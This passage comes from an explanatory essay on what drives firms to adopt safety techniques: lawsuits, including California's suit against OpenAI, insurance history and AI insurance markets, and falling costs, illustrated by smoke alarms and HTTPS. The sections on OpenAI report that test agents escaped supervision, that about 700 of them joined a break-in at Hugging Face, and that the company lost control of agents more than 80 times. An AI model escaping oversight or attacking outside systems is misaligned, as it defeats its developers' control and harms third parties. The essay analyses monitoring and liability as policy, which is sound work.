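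They have also left the legal standard open. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go forward and was willing to treat the app as a product, which would make ordinary product liability apply. But in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement costs a firm money, so it raises s, but it leaves other developers without a ruling on what care the law requires.

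### California's case against OpenAI

The lawsuits over the break-in at Hugging Face concern supervision. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI first, in a complaint dated 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law. The complaint also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit was not the victim of the hack, so the court may first have to decide whether it can sue.

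On 16 November, two months after his office announced an investigation, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

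OpenAI replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, Barmann reports. The company said it took such failures seriously and would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it supervises models during testing, which would make this the first AI suit to compel such a change. The suit did not prompt the changes OpenAI has already made, since the company extended its monitoring in August, three months before the state sued. But an order could make the monitoring harder to drop, which OpenAI could otherwise do to save money once attention moved on.

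The size of any penalty is hard to predict, which also worries insurers. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as one violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted ten million Californians whom the company had misled about its safeguards, the maximum would be $25 billion.

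A lawsuit can also bring out facts, because a judge can order a company to hand over records. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. After the break-in, outside investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them, so these records may be the most useful thing the case produces.

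### What reasonable care could require of a developer

California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights), not negligence. A court could therefore decide the case without ruling on what a careful developer does. But some victim of an AI accident will eventually sue for negligence, and the older cases suggest how the argument might go.

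The developer would probably argue that it followed industry custom. OpenAI came close to this argument when it told California that all the major laboratories have the same problem. Since *The T. J. Hooper*, such an argument may persuade a jury but cannot decide the case. It also weakens once one firm does better, as OpenAI says it now does. California's rules of evidence would keep a victim of the July break-in from using OpenAI's later monitoring to prove negligence, but they probably would not protect a competitor that left its own tests unmonitored in 2027. A plaintiff suing that competitor could cite OpenAI's monitoring, much as Hand cited the one towing line that supplied radios.

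A court could only partly apply Hand's formula. The burden is fairly clear, since OpenAI has estimated how much computing power its monitoring uses. The probability was a guess until recently, but if OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a court could at least see that escapes happen repeatedly. The loss is the hardest term to estimate, because the known incidents have done limited damage while the state fears attacks on hospitals and power grids. A jury might find that monitoring was not worth the burden if it considered only past losses, but it would almost certainly find the opposite if it counted possible catastrophes.

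A company's own promises could matter more in court than the negligence formula. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and a jury can understand a broken promise more easily than an estimate of the probability of harm. A plaintiff could also argue that a developer was careless by its own standard if it ignored the framework it published under California's SB 53. But such cases give companies a reason to promise less.

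Liability has the same weaknesses when applied to AI. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for most accidents but would be judgment-proof against a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. A developer that sells access to its model for a few cents a request may also be in DuPont's position if courts hold it responsible for every product its customers build. It might then refuse to supply hospitals, for example, even though the model could do some good there.

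Courts are also slow. Osorio was injured in April 2005, and his appeal ended in October 2011. Saws changed so little in those years that the ruling still applied to the ones in the shops. On the same timetable, a final ruling on the Hugging Face break-in would come around the start of 2033, when the models and the ways of supervising them will be very different.

Congress could also end such suits early. A comprehensive AI bill is pending with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a federal law left developers free to choose how they supervise their models, a developer could argue, as Honda did about airbags, that no state jury may hold it liable for its choice.

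## Insurance prices, inspections and exclusions

A court can take six years to decide whether a firm should have adopted a safety technique, but an insurer has to make a similar judgment every year when it prices the firm's policy. The insurer also usually pays when the firm loses in court. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers pay about 90% of the money accident victims receive.

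An insurer can speed up the adoption of a safety technique by charging less to firms that use it, sending inspectors to check for it, making cover conditional on it, paying for research that improves it, or refusing to insure firms without it. But insurance can also slow adoption through moral hazard, since an insured firm no longer pays for its own accidents.

### How a premium enters the adoption rule

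An uninsured firm compares the cost of a technique with s × Δp × L, the harm it expects to pay for and could avoid. Managers can only guess at those three terms. Insurance replaces them with a figure on an invoice. A fully insured firm adopts when

c < D + b

D is the difference between the yearly premium without the technique and the premium with it. The managers no longer need to estimate the chance of an accident, because the insurer has already estimated it.

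The same formula shows how moral hazard works. If an insurer can't tell which firms use the technique, it has to charge them all the same price, so D is zero. In the earlier example, the uninsured firm saved $1 million a year by adopting a $2 million technique. With full insurance and no discount, it saves nothing, so it has even less reason to adopt. Insurers reduce this problem by making the firm pay part of each loss. If the firm pays 10%, adopting the technique saves it $100,000 a year.

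An insurer also can't keep offering a discount larger than what it saves in claims, which is $1 million a year in the example. An uninsured firm was $1 million short of adopting. A fully insured firm no longer keeps the saving from fewer losses, so it would need a discount of $2 million, more than any insurer could afford. Accurate pricing therefore only restores the incentive the firm had before it bought insurance. Insurance can improve on that only if the firm's original incentives were flawed in a way an insurer can correct.

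One such fault is poor judgment about rare events. Suppose a different technique costs $600,000 a year, and the managers think it lowers the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, but the true figure is 0.5. They expect it to save $200,000 a year, so they decline it. An insurer that has covered hundreds of similar firms may know the true figure, and can offer a discount of up to $1 million a year.

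### When insurance reduces harm

Trout builds a general theory on this idea. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance against AI failures, so he has an interest in the answer, though he did the research before he joined and without the company's money. He says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" on safety when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

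The first step of his two-step test is to look for distortions, meaning reasons why firms take too little care even before they buy insurance. The table lists the main ones he thinks insurers can correct.

| Distortion | Why firms take too little care | What an insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment-proof firms | They cannot pay for the worst accidents | Charge for those accidents in advance, if the law makes firms buy cover |
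| Shared benefits of research | Rivals copy the results for free | Fund research for all its clients |
| Shared reputation | One firm's disaster hurts the whole industry, but each firm hopes the others will prevent it | Set standards for everyone it covers |
| Neglect of rare disasters | Managers round small risks down to zero | Estimate the risk and put it into the price |
| Short careers | Managers leave before a rare accident happens | Turn a distant loss into a yearly cost |

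Trout finds the most room for improvement in large, rare accidents that hurt bystanders. Customers can refuse to buy a product that injures people, which gives its maker a reason to be careful, but people living near a nuclear plant have no such power over its owner. Whether insurers will work to improve safety depends on the kind of client and risk, and on whether insurers compete in ways that reward careful pricing.

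The evidence on compulsory insurance is mixed. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond to pay for cleaning up their wells. About 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. Compulsory car insurance, however, seems to have made roads more dangerous. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers in American states. One likely reason for the difference is that car insurers at the time could see drivers' records but not how carefully they drove. The Texas gains also came partly from bad operators closing rather than from operators adopting safety techniques.

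Legal scholars disagree about which result is typical. *Outsourcing Regulation*, by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012), compares insurers to regulators because both must assess harm and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Supporters of this view cite insurers that enforce safety codes, audit clients, pay for research and even lobby for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), and doubters cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, or helped clients tick boxes and hide damaging information.

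Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm and mainly disagree about how often. Competition explains many of the cases where it doesn't. Most business policies last a year, so an insurer that spends money on making a client safer may lose that client to a cheaper rival before it gets the benefit. Trout argues that insurers do better at reducing harm when a few of them cover most of an industry. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

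### Steam boilers: inspection before the law

In the mid-nineteenth century, boilers in American factories and steamboats often exploded, and many people blamed fate or mysterious gases. A group of young men in Hartford, Connecticut, who had been meeting to discuss science since 1857, thought the causes were ordinary, such as corrosion, poor iron and stuck valves. If so, a trained inspector could find most faults in time. An association of steam users in Manchester, England, was already inspecting its members' boilers on that principle.

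In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year, a group in Hartford founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its policies combined insurance with regular inspections, and an owner who refused to repair a dangerous boiler could lose coverage. The company spent far more on inspections than on claims, so its customers were paying mostly for the inspections.

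The inspections changed more than one term in the adoption rule. A mill owner could not see inside a working boiler and did not know how likely it was to burst, but the inspector could look inside it and had seen hundreds of others. Inspection also cost less when one company did it for many mills than when each hired its own engineer. A sound boiler was also less likely to stop the mill, so the owner benefited even if no accident would have happened.

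The Hartford company, an insurer, had been inspecting boilers for about forty years before a state adopted a full boiler code. Federal law had covered steamboats since 1838, but factory boilers were subject only to scattered state and city rules. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts created a board to write boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national model code in 1915, drawing on specifications that the Hartford company had developed.

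Boilers kept exploding during those forty years because insurance was voluntary and owners with the worst boilers were the least likely to get it. Comparing insured with uninsured boilers overstates how much inspections helped, because the insurer turned away the most dangerous ones. Inspections also couldn't catch every fault. Engineers blamed the Brockton explosion on a crack hidden in a riveted seam, a fault that inspectors could rarely see and that only a better design could prevent. The new codes covered design and also applied to owners who had never bought insurance. Many states then let insurers' inspectors do the legally required checks, so insurers provided staff that a new public agency would otherwise have had to find.

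### Sprinklers: cheap cover for mills, none for garment workers

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a textile manufacturer in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had reduced the fire risk at his mill. The insurer refused because it charged all mills about the same rate. Allen then persuaded other mill owners to form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. The members inspected one another's mills, admitted only those that met their standards, and shared any premiums left over at the end of the year, so safer mills meant larger refunds for all members.

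Factory mutuals of this kind were well established when Henry Parmelee, a piano maker in New Haven, Connecticut, patented an automatic sprinkler in 1874. Heat from a fire melted solder, which opened a valve overhead. In the 1880s Frederick Grinnell of Providence sold a more reliable version, and engineers working for the mutuals tested the competing designs. A mutual could then tell its members which sprinklers worked and reward those who installed them.

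Suppose fire insurance on a $500,000 mill costs 1% of its value a year, or $5,000. If sprinklers costing $10,000 halve the premium, they save $2,500 a year and pay for themselves in four years, even without a fire. By the end of the nineteenth century, about 25 years after Parmelee's patent, sprinklers were close to standard in the mills that the factory mutuals covered.

Sprinklers sold much more slowly without an insurance discount. When Parmelee's sprinkler reached Britain in the early 1880s, mill owners were reluctant to pay for it unless their insurers cut their premiums, and by 1883 only about ten British factories had it. Sales grew once British insurers wrote installation rules and offered discounts. In the United States, ordinary insurers that had lost mills to mutual insurers formed their own association in 1890 to compete for buildings with sprinklers. In 1895, installers around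 Boston were using nine different standards for pipe size and spacing, and the next year a group made up mainly of fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association to write a common one.

The discounts did not reach every factory. On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle Waist Company in New York killed 146 garment workers on the upper floors of a building without sprinklers, 37 years after Parmelee patented his sprinkler. The owners collected about $60,000 more from their insurers than they could document in losses, or roughly $400 for each person who died. Brokers earned a percentage of the premium, so a discount would have cut their pay, and no group of fellow owners inspected the factory. The policies covered stock and machines but not workers, so the premiums did not reflect the risk to workers' lives.

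Discounts also fail when they are too small. *Home Fire Sprinkler Cost Assessment* (Fire Protection Research Foundation, 2008) put the cost of sprinklers in new American houses at about $1.61 per square foot and the average insurance discount at 7%. For a 2,400-square-foot house with a $1,000 premium, the owner would spend nearly $3,900 to save $70 a year, and would take 55 years to recover the money. Cotton mills were far more likely to burn down than houses, so their owners could save more on premiums.

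### Cyber insurance: twenty years without looking inside

Insurance against hacking and data theft is the closest recent comparison for insuring AI. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Over the next two decades, insurers removed digital losses from their ordinary policies and sold separate cover for them. That market became large only after breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers claims to learn from.

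The market grew but did little to improve security. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked clients shallow questions and seldom held them to their answers. They also argued that insurers helped finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransom payments. CSIS accepts most of this account and attributes the problem to insurers having no way to check what clients did. In the adoption rule, an insurer that relies on a questionnaire bases D on what the client claims to have installed.

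A 2022 lawsuit shows the weakness of that method. Travelers, an American insurer, had sold a cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After hackers attacked the company, Travelers found that the company had used this protection only for its firewall. Travelers sued to cancel the policy, and the company agreed. The threat of losing cover might make future applicants more careful, but Travelers checked this applicant's claim only after the attack.

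*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through deals with cloud companies, and have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. This conflicts with CSIS's view that insurers never developed the tools to see inside client companies. Both may be partly right, since a scan from outside can find an unpatched server but can't show whether staff respond to its alarms. If Trout is right about the recent changes, insurers took more than twenty years to begin checking.

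Insurers can also keep a client from learning as much from its own accidents. Trout notes that some send lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, so that victims will not have evidence of negligence. This reduces what the insurer pays without making anyone safer. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches weaken this incentive, because a company that has to report an incident gains less by keeping its causes secret.

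### Insurance for businesses that use AI

Most business policies written before about 2023 did not mention AI and covered losses from it by default, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Silent cover creates almost pure moral hazard, because the insurer pays if a company's chatbot gives harmful advice, but the premium is the same whether or not the company tests the chatbot.

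Insurers must decide whether they can insure a risk before they can price it. Many use nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), a think tank funded by the insurance industry, applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. It found that generative AI fails three criteria, has some difficulty with five and has little difficulty with one. The last column marks the three failures that CSIS discusses in detail.

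| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI | Fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Failures may follow from poor testing | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One faulty model can harm thousands of clients at once | Yes |
| Average loss | A typical size of claim | Losses range from hundreds of dollars to $1.5 billion | Yes |
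| Frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Few records so far | No |
| Information | Knowledge close to the client's own | Insurers rarely see which models a client uses, or how | Yes |
| Premiums | A price that covers the risk and clients can pay | Uncertainty makes cover expensive for small firms | No |
| Limits | Cover high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums | No |
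| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content | No |
| Law | Clear rules on who is liable | Copyright and liability law are still changing | No |

The Geneva Association admits that these ratings are subjective. Its survey of 600 people who buy insurance for businesses in six countries also found that more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. It advises caution about the second figure because it is easy to promise money in a survey. It also warns that the firms most eager to buy cover tend to have already had serious AI failures. An insurer that can't tell them from careful firms would attract too many bad risks and have to raise its prices, which would drive the careful firms away.

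Many insurers have responded by preparing exclusions for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional clause that removes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that excludes any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a victim's lawyer could end a company's cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups asked for exclusions in 2026. CSIS also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April.

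An insurer need not use the clause once it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use it. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August, with no state-approved product to replace the cover they removed. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, so it would lose business if insurers withdrew.

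An exclusion ends the moral hazard of silent cover, because a company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a better reason to test it. But the company gets no advice from its insurer about which tests work and no reward for doing them. A small firm may also be unable to pay damages, which would leave its customers to bear the loss. CSIS worries mainly that firms without cover will avoid AI altogether. Its paper recommends licensed private verifiers of AI systems and was supported by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes them.

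A few insurers instead name AI in the policy and check how the client uses it. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with a client and pays if the AI system performs worse. Armilla covers errors and fabricated answers up to $25 million. AIUC, Trout's employer, insures AI agents for up to $50 million if they pass its own safety standard, and outside testers repeat the checks every quarter. The Hartford company offered boiler owners the same arrangement in 1866, and it makes a client's premium depend on what the client does.

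Google faced a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries, more than twice the largest insurance limit on offer. Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about uninsurable AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to grow, as one did for hacking. They may well be right about the market, but the one for hacking took about twenty years to develop and did little to improve security in that time.

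### Insurance for the companies that build AI

The specialist policies cover businesses that use AI, so they would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's tests. Frontier AI developers have larger amounts at stake, and insurers have less influence over them.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. Capacity is the money that insurers are willing to risk on one kind of loss. A large manufacturer can buy billions of dollars of fire cover because its factories are unlikely to burn down at the same time as everyone else's, but a fault in one popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day.

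Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors was five times the insurance cover that OpenAI reportedly had. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), which describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves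 from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. The warning about insurers' capacity agrees with what Kalinich and CSIS report.

The developers can also do without insurance for ordinary lawsuits. Anthropic reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so its copyright settlement equals about 17 days of revenue. A mill owner who lost his insurance in 1880 could lose his mill, but a developer with this much revenue can refuse an insurer's conditions and pay its own claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered doing this through a captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself. A captive can spread a cost over several years, but its parent controls it, so it is unlikely to demand anything the parent does not already want to do.

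Contracts further reduce developers' exposure. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Copyright claims are an exception. A customer that paid $100,000 and lost $10 million because of a faulty model could recover at most 1% of its loss, and its own insurer may now exclude the rest. This makes the term s in the developer's adoption rule close to zero for most harm to customers.

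Insurers would have trouble judging a developer even if it wanted cover. CSIS reports that Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and that this restriction also left insurers unable to test it. Insurance may not cover public penalties at all. California law forbids insurers to pay the fines that the state can win in an unfair-competition suit, such as the one it filed against OpenAI in November, so insurers have no reason to offer a discount for avoiding those fines.

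There is no public evidence that any insurer has required a frontier developer to monitor its agents during training or testing as a condition of cover. A discount on a $300 million policy would be far too small to pay for the computing power that OpenAI's monitoring uses.

### A mutual for AI developers, or a federal backstop

Trout thinks insurers could still improve safety at these companies because several of the distortions he describes are strong there. Developers are racing for market share, rivals can copy their safety research, and one disaster could turn the public against all of them. In 2025 he found little sign that the largest developers were judgment-proof in the usual way, though in his 2026 article he adds that a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt any of them.

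He proposes a mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers. It would charge each member according to its risk, inspect members and fund shared research. In his 2026 article, he suggests that the government first encourage the companies to form one voluntarily. If they refuse, the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and make insurers offer it through a joint company. In his 2025 paper, he also proposes barring developers from using captive insurers to meet such a requirement, and limiting the requirement to large, rare accidents, since markets and ordinary liability deal better with small ones.

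Trout's main precedent is the nuclear industry. In 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities formed a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has required its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body. Through the mutual, a poor inspection cost a utility money. Trout also says that in the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 per year of reactor operation, while a government study put it at 1 in 20,000. The Three Mile Island accident happened after American reactors had run for a total of several hundred years, which is much closer to the insurers' figure. One accident can't prove an estimate right, but it is some evidence that insurers can judge a rare risk with very little data.

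Critics doubt that this would carry over to AI. Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability insurers to price AI risk in ways that do little to make firms safer, as they did with hacking. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage reckless growth. He adds that insurers can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it, which nobody could do to a reactor. But reactors change slowly, so insurers had years to learn about each design. An AI developer may replace its best model several times a year, and insurers can learn little about the new model from testing the old one. A mutual's members would also have to let rivals' representatives examine their most valuable secrets, which is easier for utilities in separate regions.

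A second group of proposals would have the government pay for the largest losses. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. Each plant's owner buys private insurance, all the owners contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and Congress has promised to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. The private insurance and the shared fund total roughly $16 billion. In July 2026 AIUC, the broker Aon, two insurers and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance on the nuclear model.

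CSIS supports preparing a federal backstop but would wait for more data on losses before introducing it. It notes that reactors are few and easy to find, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, so officials would struggle to define which failures count. A backstop also creates its own moral hazard. The July report warns that the federal program for terrorism insurance has worked as a subsidy, and Price-Anderson limits what a nuclear operator can owe. If Congress capped AI developers' liability at $20 billion, developers and their insurers would pay for 2% of the harm from an accident that did $1 trillion of damage.

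An insurer with a cap would therefore set its discounts for precautions against the worst accidents far too low. Inspection is less affected, because an insurer can check whether a precaution is in place without pricing a catastrophe correctly. An insurer with $20 billion of its own money at risk would have good reason to check that a developer had switched on its monitors before a test like the one in July.

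## Falling cost

Inventors and manufacturers can make a safety technique cheaper, whereas an insurance discount only reimburses a firm for part of its cost. A lower price reduces c in the adoption rule, so a firm that had good reason to refuse the technique at the old price may adopt it without an accident, a mandate or a lawsuit.

### Four parts of the cost

Besides buying a safety technique, a firm has to install it and train staff to use it. The technique may also make the work slower or worse, as early ground proximity warnings did when their false alarms distracted pilots. All of this adds to c. Rivals may also take some of the firm's customers while it installs and tests the technique, which lowers b, the firm's other gains.

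In the running example, the technique costs $2 million a year and saves the firm $1 million. Suppose $600,000 of that cost is equipment, $300,000 is installation and training, and $1.1 million is slower work. If the supplier gave the equipment away, the technique would still cost $1.4 million and the firm would decline it. If an engineer removed the slowdown instead, the cost would fall to $900,000 and the firm would adopt it.

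### Home smoke alarms

American factories and offices had smoke detectors from the 1940s, but these needed wiring. In the early 1970s, professionally installed alarms for a three-bedroom house cost about $1,000, according to Laurens County's *Smoke Detectors*. Most early detectors contained a speck of radioactive material that let a small current flow through the air between two plates. Smoke weakened the current, which set off the alarm.

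In 1964 the engineer Lyman Blackwell showed Duane Pearsall, the founder of Statitrol, a prototype of a battery-powered smoke alarm. A household could fix it to the ceiling with two screws, so the design lowered the price and removed the electrician's bill. But the Atomic Energy Commission did not allow radioactive detectors in homes until 1969, and the fire protection standard for homes did not cover battery models until 1974, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*. Statitrol began mass production in 1975, eleven years after the prototype.

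The table's price and sales figures come from the National Bureau of Standards' *Smoke Detector Design and Smoke Properties* (1978) and Business Week's *The blazing market for smoke alarms* (1977). The ownership figures come from other sources from the same period and from later surveys, including Ahrens's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (2019) and *Smoke Alarm History*.

| Year | Usual price | Alarms sold | US homes with an alarm |
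|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $125 | 50,000 | about 5% |
| 1975 | – | – | just under 10% |
| 1976 | $35 (early 1977) | about 5 million | between 10% and 20% |
| 1977 | $25 | 12–14 million | 22% |
| 1980 | – | – | 50% |
| 1984 | – | – | 75% |
| 1990 | – | – | about 90% |
| Since 2000 | – | – | 96–97% |

Sources disagree about how many homes had smoke alarms in 1976. IEEE Spectrum puts ownership at 20% by the end of that year, while Business Week put it below 10% the following March. The country had 71 million households, so sales of 5 million could have added at most 7 percentage points, and the true figure was probably between the two. Counted from 1975, the response time was about 15 years, and half of all homes had an alarm within five years.

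The average price of an alarm fell by 80% in six years, or by nearly 87% after inflation. The National Bureau of Standards credited higher sales and better electronics. Chipmakers had begun to sell a single component that held nearly all the circuitry, so a company could make alarms with almost no research of its own. About 130 companies were selling alarms by early 1977, although only 20 made them. The price war also led some makers to cut corners, and the industry had three major recalls in two years.

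Cheaper smoke alarms greatly reduced the cost of saving a life. Fire Engineering's *Why Smoke Detectors Don't Fulfill Great Expectations for Saving Lives* cites a 1973 estimate that alarms in about 18,000 households would save one life a year. If each alarm lasted 15 years, each life saved would cost about $1.2 million at $1,000 a house. At $25 a house, it would cost about $30,000, excluding batteries. The household also kept nearly all the benefit (s was close to 100%), so a lower price was enough to make many families buy.

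A low price alone did not start the boom. The Sears catalogue offered Statitrol's battery alarm for $37.88 in 1972, but three years later fewer than one home in ten had an alarm of any kind. By then the revised standard had made battery models acceptable. Government tests in 1975 and 1976 then showed that alarms would save lives, and large companies advertised heavily. General Electric spent more than $2.5 million advertising its alarm in 1976.

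Building codes explain only part of the rise in the share of homes with smoke alarms, from 22% in 1977 to 50% in 1980. From 1974 the federal government required alarms in new homes bought with its mortgage insurance, and by early 1977, building codes in 19 states required them in new homes. But Americans were building about two million homes a year, less than 3% of all homes. Even if every new home had an alarm, new homes would account for less than a third of the rise.

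Laws covering existing homes could reach more people. In 1976 Montgomery County, Maryland, ordered alarms in every existing home by July 1978. Five years after the law took effect, firefighters tested the alarms in 651 owner-occupied homes there and in neighbouring Fairfax County, Virginia, which had no such law. They found no alarm in 6% of the Montgomery homes and 16% of the Fairfax homes, and no working alarm in 17% and 30% respectively. Most Fairfax homes had alarms without a law, but the comparison suggests that Montgomery's law, though barely enforced, raised the share of homes with alarms by about ten percentage points. The two counties may have differed in other ways.

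By the mid-1980s, price was no longer the main obstacle to owning a smoke alarm. CDC's *Prevalence of Smoke Detectors in Private Residences*, a 1985 telephone survey of 435 people in one Georgia county, found that 76% had an alarm. Among those without one, 52% said they kept forgetting or putting it off, and only 16% mentioned cost. Home visits to a non-random sample of respondents showed that nearly 30% of the installed alarms did not work.

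Giving smoke alarms away did not ensure that homes had working ones. *Surveillance and Prevention of Residential-Fire Injuries* (Mallonee, Istre and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1990 programme in Oklahoma City, in which volunteers handed out 10,100 free alarms in the area with the most fire injuries. Firefighters found a properly installed, working alarm in 61% of the homes they checked after three months, and in 45% after four years. The yearly injury rate fell by 80% in that area and rose slightly in the rest of the city. Mallonee and colleagues thought the alarms alone could not explain so large a fall, since the number of fires had also dropped and the programme had taught people about fire safety.

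A randomised trial in inner London was less encouraging. DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002), in *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*, compared 40 electoral wards and found that free alarms did not reduce injuries, mostly because people installed or maintained few of them. The London result deserves more weight because wards were assigned alarms at random, while Oklahoma City chose its worst area, where injuries might have fallen anyway.

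Battery-powered smoke alarms avoid the expense of wiring, but owners have to keep a working battery in them. Ahrens reports that between 2012 and 2016, battery alarms sounded in 81% of the home fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 94% for wired alarms. When battery-only alarms failed, someone had removed or disconnected the battery in half of the cases, and the battery was dead in another third. People often disable an alarm because cooking keeps setting it off. For these households, the main problem is the disruption, which a free alarm does not reduce.

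### Web encryption

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, prevents outsiders from reading or altering a page on its way to the reader. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a small file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that the site's owner controls its address. Netscape built encryption into its browser in the mid-1990s, but twenty years later most page loads were still unencrypted. Site owners paid for certificates that mainly protected their visitors.

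Encryption once slowed web servers, but faster processors had mostly removed that slowdown by 2010, when Google reported that encryption used less than 1% of the processing on the machines that served Gmail. StartCom gave away basic certificates for years before 2015, but administrators had to apply for them, install them and renew them by hand. Installation was the remaining obstacle, and a mistake or a missed renewal could make a site unreachable.

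The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group launched Let's Encrypt to the public in December 2015, removing both the fee and the manual work of getting a website certificate. A program on the site's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random code. The program puts the code at an agreed place on the site. Let's Encrypt checks that the code is there and issues the certificate. The program then installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires. Internet engineers have since made this procedure a standard, according to APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026).

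Let's Encrypt says that the share of encrypted connections worldwide rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives a higher starting share of 39%, which *10th December 2025* (Willison, 2025) dates to the start of 2016. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure comes from a year or more before Let's Encrypt launched. If so, encryption was already spreading when free automated certificates became available.

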